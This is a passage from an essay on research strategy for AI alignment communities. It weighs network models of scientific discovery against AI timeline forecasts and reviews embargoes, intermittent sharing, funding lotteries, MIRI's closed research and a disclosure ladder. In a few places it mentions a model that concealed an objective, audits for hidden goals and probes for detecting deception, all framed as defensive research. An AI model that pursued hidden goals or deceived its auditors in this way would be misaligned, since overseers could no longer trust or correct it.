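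The two groups forecast different events, neither of which is exactly the deadline for alignment research. An automated coder would probably bring that deadline closer, but it would also shorten the rounds of any research that consists mostly of running code. The forecasts still give a rough range for *h*. An 80% chance by 2100, with half of that by 2050, means a 40% chance in 24 years, or about 2% a year if the annual chance is constant. A median less than two years away implies about 30% a year or more.

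If a late answer is as bad as a wrong one, even the slower forecast is about 90 times too fast for the ring of 100 and four times too fast for the sparse group of six. If a late answer does no harm, the ring of 100 is better on the panel's forecast only when a wrong answer is more than about 60 times as bad as a right one is good, and the group of six only when it is nearly twice as bad. On the AI Futures forecast, the slow networks are better only if the fast network's answer is practically worthless.

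The fast network still does better when we are unsure which forecasters are right. If we give each forecast an even chance and rounds are weekly, the fast group of six has about a 47% chance of being right in time, and the slow group about 25%. Nearly all of the slow group's chance comes from the possibility that the panel is right.

A constant *h* is a simplification, since people may learn more about the deadline as it approaches. If they knew the date exactly, they could pick the sparsest network that would reliably finish before it. With weekly rounds and a deadline three years away, a complete network of 100 would finish with time to spare, but the ring would be less than a tenth of the way to its usual finishing time. Zollman similarly recommends a well-connected group when speed matters a lot, or when its members' first estimates are probably close to the truth. He would limit information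 when being right matters however long it takes.

### If the companies slow down

A slower pace of AI development would reduce *h*, and in September 2026 some leaders of AI companies asked for one. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for evaluators inside the labs, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported the same month that Altman agreed the companies needed to pace the frontier. But Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, which affect how much outsiders learn but don't by themselves give researchers more time. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

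Only a large slowdown would change which network is best on accuracy alone. On the panel's forecast, the yearly chance of the deadline would have to fall to about a quarter of its present value before the sparse group of six did better than the fast one, and to about a ninetieth before the ring of 100 did. A one-year pause would allow 52 weekly rounds, enough for a complete network of 100 to answer a question twice, with a fresh group the second time. In that year, the ring would get less than 3% of the way to its average finishing time.

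A different agreement could do more. If the companies promised not to release a system while a question about its safety remained open, a late answer would delay the release and so do less harm than a wrong one. For a group of six that considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good, this would raise the limit from 0.5% a year to 4.7%. The sparse network would then be the better choice on the panel's forecast, even if the pace of AI did not change.

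## Ways to keep researchers independent on purpose

Instead of settling permanently on a ring or a complete network, members of a community can work apart for a few months and then compare everything, or share every result but agree that somebody will keep testing an unpopular approach. Arrangements like these are meant to preserve transient diversity while slowing research much less than a permanently sparse network would.

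Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that such arrangements all work by keeping a group's solutions diverse for longer. They reviewed several families of models, including Zollman's and the landscape models, and concluded that anything with this effect improves the solution the group finally agrees on but also delays the agreement. Their examples include sparse networks, occasional contact, imperfect copying, reluctance to switch and distrust of outsiders.

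The models they reviewed assume that the problem is well defined and too hard for one person, and that people agree on how good a solution is and willingly share what they know. Alignment researchers who choose between research programmes often disagree about whether a result is progress, and frontier labs do not share everything, so the principle may hold less well for them. The evidence that the principle is general is also mixed. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) describes a long-running debate in which some studies favour networks that slow information down and others favour efficient ones.

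### Exchanging results at intervals

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested occasional contact in groups of three people. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each to look for the shortest route that visited all 25 cities on a map and returned to the start. Depending on the group, people saw the other members' latest routes and distances every round, every third round or never.

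| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Rounds spent close to the shortest route | Chance of improving a close route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 18.5% | 2.9% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 8.0% | 7.1% |

A route counts as close if it had 22 or 23 of its 25 legs right and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest. Somebody improved a close route in 0.5% of all rounds with constant contact, 0.9% with occasional contact and 0.6% with none (the product of the last two columns). People in constant contact got close more often but then tried few new routes, while those without contact kept trying new routes but got close less often.

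Groups with occasional contact also drew routes that were as good on average as those of groups with constant contact, and groups without contact did worse. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most in the rounds when she could see the others' routes, because a worse route could contain a good section that hers lacked.

The benefit disappeared when the software let people reload their own best route with one click, and all three kinds of group then found the shortest route 38% to 39% of the time. People who could return to their best answer explored less, which suggests that a permanent record of the best result so far, such as a public ranking of methods, could reduce the benefit of working apart.

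Bernstein and colleagues assigned the conditions at random, so their experiment is good evidence about cause, but the sample was modest. With 514 trials spread over six conditions, intermittent contact's 15-point lead over constant contact is about two standard errors, and its lead over no contact could easily be chance. The difference in the quality of each group's best route was clearer, with constant contact well behind the other two. The experiment supports the idea that constant copying narrows a search, but it does not test whether bad luck makes groups abandon good methods, because participants always knew exactly how long a route was.

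Interpretability teams working on the same model could publish together once a quarter instead of whenever each finishes. The interval has to be long enough for a team to develop its own idea. Three months might be enough for a choice between experiments, but researchers who reconsider their whole programme every three years would still see about a dozen releases between decisions.

### Separate teams that pool their results later

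Teams can also work apart on one question until an agreed date and then pool everything. In the earlier example of two sealed labs, this did better than full sharing only if the labs eventually exchanged data rather than only conclusions.

Wu and O'Connor describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which groups of six developed technologies that built on earlier ones, and an early choice could close off later possibilities. Groups whose members all saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Less connected groups were much more likely to reach them, because small teams followed different paths and then combined what they had found.

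In a simulation, Gomez and Lazer (2019, *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*) found that groups did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge worked near one another, because this preserved differences across the whole network. Mixing people with different abilities locally worked best at every time scale. An alignment funder might therefore keep specialists in agent foundations together but make sure each team has both a mathematician and an engineer.

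Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes Bret Beheim's analysis of 400 years of opening moves in the board game Go. The variety of openings grew as the game spread, then collapsed as players joined larger communities, moved online and began to learn from AI programs that play better than people. Beheim argues that partly separated communities preserve variety best. But some of the lost variety may have been an improvement, because players may have learned from the programs that some openings were bad.

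Two groups could use this arrangement to study whether probes can detect deception. Each would choose its own models and methods, share everything internally, and release its data and failed attempts on the same day a year later. Both groups may spend months on the same unsuccessful approach. A common release date also addresses the risk that a researcher who holds back a finding will lose credit to someone who publishes first.

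### Committing to a view before seeing other people's

Researchers can keep their judgements independent for periods much shorter than a year. A reading group could ask each member to write down how likely an approach is to work before anyone speaks, and a forum could show a poll's results only to readers who have already answered. Bernstein and colleagues cite earlier research on brainstorming in which sharing ideas early reduced their number and quality. In the cascade model, the majority choice of fifteen people who choose privately is far more reliable than that of fifteen who can see each other's choices.

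Writing down views before a discussion takes a few minutes, although people may then feel obliged to defend what they wrote. It also does nothing to stop a group from abandoning an approach, because everybody has seen the same evidence once the discussion is over. But it does record how the members differed, and a funder who learns that three of them were at 45% knows that the group was not confident in its rejection.

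Hiding scores and authors' names helps readers judge posts independently. In an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, one fake early upvote raised comments' final ratings by a quarter, and LessWrong posts start with a strong upvote from their own author. The site could hide each post's score and author for two days while still collecting votes. It would also have to show those posts in random order, because ranking them by score would reveal the scores.

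If a forum hid scores, readers would spend more time on weak posts, and if it hid authors' names, readers would lose useful information about who has been right before. In a field of several hundred people, many readers would also recognise the writing or the project. A forum could test hidden scores with little effort by hiding them on a random half of new posts and comparing how well each half's final ratings matched the judgement of experts who had never seen any scores.

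### Keeping unpopular approaches alive without hiding anything

Wu and O'Connor consider which of the mechanisms in the models would work in a real scientific community. They favour promoting the work of researchers their field has tended to ignore, since this adds different assumptions and hypotheses without hiding any results. They advise against a general reduction in communication because scientists want to share their work, the benefit is small when a problem is easy, and too little contact can leave a community permanently divided. They also advise against encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias, though mild versions of both help groups in simulations. They reject prejudice against some researchers' work, which has a similar effect but is unjust.

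Their most practical proposal is for funders to coordinate, giving most of the money to the most promising approaches and a smaller share to the rest. Researchers could then share all their results, because the budget would keep the minority approaches going even when nobody else believes in them. Funders could also offer long grants where changing direction is expensive, and compensate people who take on work that is less likely to bring credit.

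Reviewers tend to prefer safe and familiar projects, so Wu and O'Connor also discuss lotteries. A funder could reject the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept a few exceptional ones, and choose among the rest at random, giving better odds to the approaches it prefers. If an unpopular approach had a 10% chance at each of 20 grants, it would have an 88% chance of receiving at least one.

Coordination of this kind is harder when companies fund much of the research. Wu and O'Connor note that businesses fund 72% of research and development in the United States. In alignment, the frontier labs choose their own programmes, and outside funders cannot see all of them. A funder could still pay a small agent foundations group for ten years on the condition that it publishes its failures. This would protect a theoretical programme that another team could not quickly restart.

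Individual researchers can also preserve diversity by not always copying the best solution. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) simulated communities of 100 researchers on the kind of rugged landscape described earlier. In one community, researchers periodically copied the best solution they could see, while in the other, each copied a randomly chosen neighbour whose solution was better than their own. Between exchanges, everyone tried to improve their own solution with small changes.

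The communities that copied at random were slower at first but reached better final solutions, because random copying preserves more variety. Suppose 100 people start with different solutions and can see all of them. If everyone copies the best, one solution is left after a single exchange. If each person instead copies a random solution that is better than their own, the *j*th best solution disappears with probability (*j* − 1)/99, so on average 50 of the 100 survive. Wu found that random copying kept its advantage in every setting she tried where people did not exchange solutions every round. The advantage was less reliable when they did, because one group could find a moderately good peak and attract everybody before others had explored near a better starting point.

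In a mixed community, the people who copied the best solution did better early on and still benefited from what the others found, so researchers have little personal reason to explore. The rule also requires them to know which solutions are better than their own. They can use a benchmark to compare training methods, but not to compare interpretability with agent foundations.

### Asking for more evidence before giving up

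A group can reduce the harm from bad luck by agreeing not to stop too soon. In Zollman's example, four medical researchers who share everything have a 44% chance of abandoning the better treatment. Suppose they agree to continue until even the most confident of them puts the odds against the treatment at 10 to 1. They would then stop only if failures outnumbered successes by eight. If the treatment is better and each result has a 60% chance of showing it, the probability that they ever stop is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%.

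More generally, if someone's starting odds in favour of an approach are *o* to 1, and the group stops only when her odds against it reach *K* to 1, the chance of abandoning a good approach is at most

1/(*oK*).

This works better than isolation in the same example, where two researchers with separate records still had a 30% chance of both giving up, and it lets everyone see all the data. The drawback is that groups whose approach really is worse need about 40 results on average to drop it, instead of 10.

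The extra testing adds little work when a result takes an overnight training run, but it is impractical when a result takes a three-year project. For research programmes, the group would therefore have to accept a lower standard or leave the extra testing to one small team. A lab could also say in advance what would make it return to a method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team partly did this when it reduced its work on sparse autoencoders and told other researchers that it would welcome work on the method's known defects.

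A rule with a stated threshold differs from stubbornness because everybody knows when the rule stops applying. Smaldino and colleagues list reluctance to switch among the mechanisms that help, but in Zollman's simulations, firm opinions combined with few links between people could delay agreement too long.

### Several teams on one question

In blind parallel analysis, several teams analyse the same data separately before comparing answers. Wu and O'Connor's example is the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced images of a black hole. Its four imaging teams worked in isolation, used different methods and practised on test data before analysing the real observations. The similarity of their images made it less likely that a mistake had spread from one team to another.

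Wu and O'Connor point out that this benefit is related to Zollman's but different. The telescope teams wanted to test the same claim in varied ways, not to keep rival theories alive. This variety helps against errors in analysis but not against a fault in the data that all the teams received.

Alignment researchers have already done something similar in an auditing exercise where four teams investigated one model that concealed an objective. Sheshadri and colleagues later made the exercise easier to copy. Companies could extend this to real decisions by giving three outside teams the same transcripts and asking each whether a new model was pursuing hidden goals. The companies would pay for the analysis three times, but if the teams disagreed, the companies would learn before release that the conclusion depended on the analysts' choices.

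Independent replication goes further by collecting new data. In "many labs" projects, which Wu and O'Connor also describe, several groups test one hypothesis and compare their results only at the end. This can show whether a finding holds up before it enters the literature and others build on it. It also has an advantage over ordinary replication, because no group has seen a published answer it might feel pressure to match.

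### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the organisation would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

Soares gave several reasons. Research that made intelligent systems easier to understand might also help others build more powerful ones before anyone could align them. Researchers who had to ask whether each idea was safe to publish might avoid having some ideas. He also thought privacy helped people concentrate, and noted that early scientific work had often come from people who worked alone or far from others, perhaps because they could develop a new way of thinking without constantly translating it into familiar terms. This last reason is close to the case for keeping researchers independent on purpose.

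In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research it had begun under this approach had gone more slowly than its leaders hoped, and that they were moving away from it. In late 2021, it began publishing long conversations in which its researchers debated alignment with people who disagreed with them.

MIRI's experience is weak evidence about whether isolation helps, because there was no comparable open group and the problem may have been too hard for anyone. It does show a weakness of keeping research private with no end date. MIRI published little of the work, so outsiders cannot judge whether the ideas were bad, unlucky or unfinished. Researchers in Zollman's ring can take up a method that another member has dropped, but outsiders would first have to reinvent MIRI's unpublished methods.

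### A ladder of disclosure

Navaie proposes a code for alignment research that makes openness the default and requires reasons for any exception. Its "disclosure ladder" has four levels.

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure, results and a summary of uncertainties |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and with reasons for each removal |
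| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who replicate or attack the result |
| L3, delayed release | At first only the fact that something is being withheld and why, with the material to follow once the risk falls or safeguards exist |

Navaie compares this with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects. Under his code, a lab could keep a training method secret while letting others check the evidence that the method is safe.

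A committee decides each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert. A company's own safety team may replace the expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but the committee must still include a named external reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. The members record who could misuse the material and how, how much harm that might do, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies and when they will reconsider. Their names are listed in a public log, and anyone can challenge the decision before a new committee.

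The code sets stricter requirements for claims with higher stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label conjectures clearly, record uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures needs an independent replication or a hostile test by another team.

The ladder is a proposal, and Navaie acknowledges that a lab adopting it alone would be at a disadvantage. It also doesn't provide for withholding results to keep researchers independent, because it starts with who could misuse the material. An embargo for independence would need its own justification, such as evidence that rival approaches are close and data are scarce. The public log and review date would still be useful for such embargoes, because outsiders could see that a result exists and when to expect it, both of which MIRI's policy left open.

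### What each arrangement withholds

| Arrangement | What people withhold | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams that pool later | Results and data | The other teams | Until an agreed date, perhaps a year |
| Exchange at intervals | New results | Other groups | Until the next exchange, perhaps three months |
| Writing down a view first | Other people's opinions | The person writing | Minutes or days |
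| Hidden scores and authors | Vote totals and names | Readers | A day or two |
| Funding for rival approaches | Nothing | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Copying a random better solution | Nothing | Nobody | Not applicable |
| More evidence before dropping an approach | Nothing | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Blind parallel analysis | Each team's analysis, but not the data | The other teams | Until all have finished |
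| Independent replication | Nothing, or the other groups' results | The replicating team | Until it has finished |
| MIRI's 2018 policy | Most new results | Everyone outside | No fixed end |
| Navaie's disclosure ladder | Dangerous or commercially sensitive material | The public, and sometimes everyone outside | Until a stated review |

### Delay and hidden errors

Withholding results slows people down and can leave mistakes uncorrected. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo consider how to weigh the diversity that comes from fewer links against the slower spread of good solutions. Navaie writes that opacity is itself a hazard in safety-critical work, because outsiders cannot find faults in evidence they haven't seen.

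Suppose four teams agree to work separately for a year, and after two months one of them discovers that a test they all use wrongly classifies nonsense as malicious. If that team doesn't tell the others, the other three will waste up to 30 months of work in total, and their results may all be wrong in the same direction when the teams compare them.

The teams can avoid most of this by agreeing to immediately report anything dangerous and any faults in shared tools. A warning that a test is broken helps the others measure correctly without revealing which approach is winning, so they lose little independence. Each team could also deposit its data with an outsider every month, which would make it hard to quietly drop an unwelcome result before the release date.

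The delay is also far shorter than in the models. A three-month embargo means everyone has all the results at most three months later, whereas the ring of 100 researchers took decades longer than the complete network. Still, three months is too long for a team that must decide next week whether a model is safe to release. Embargoes make sense for questions that are both hard and not urgent, and many alignment questions meet only one of these conditions. For those questions, it is better to fund rival approaches and require stronger evidence before abandoning them, because everyone can then see the evidence at once.

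Embargoes could also be unfair. Wu and O'Connor describe a model by Wu in which a small group, such as company scientists, reads everyone's results but shares none of its own. The rest of the community has less evidence, so it keeps testing doubtful options longer. The small group learns from those tests and reaches the truth more often, while the researchers who share may end up preferring the worse theory.

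Wu and O'Connor want companies to share more of their research, but they warn that a legal duty to share might discourage companies from doing the research at all. One solution they suggest is to require sharing only after a set period, so that companies can profit from their findings first and still have a reason to pay for the research. For alignment, the rule could apply only to evidence about safety and leave out the training details that competitors would copy. If public researchers adopted an embargo without such a rule, they would face the delay themselves, and the labs could still read everything on the day of release without contributing any results.
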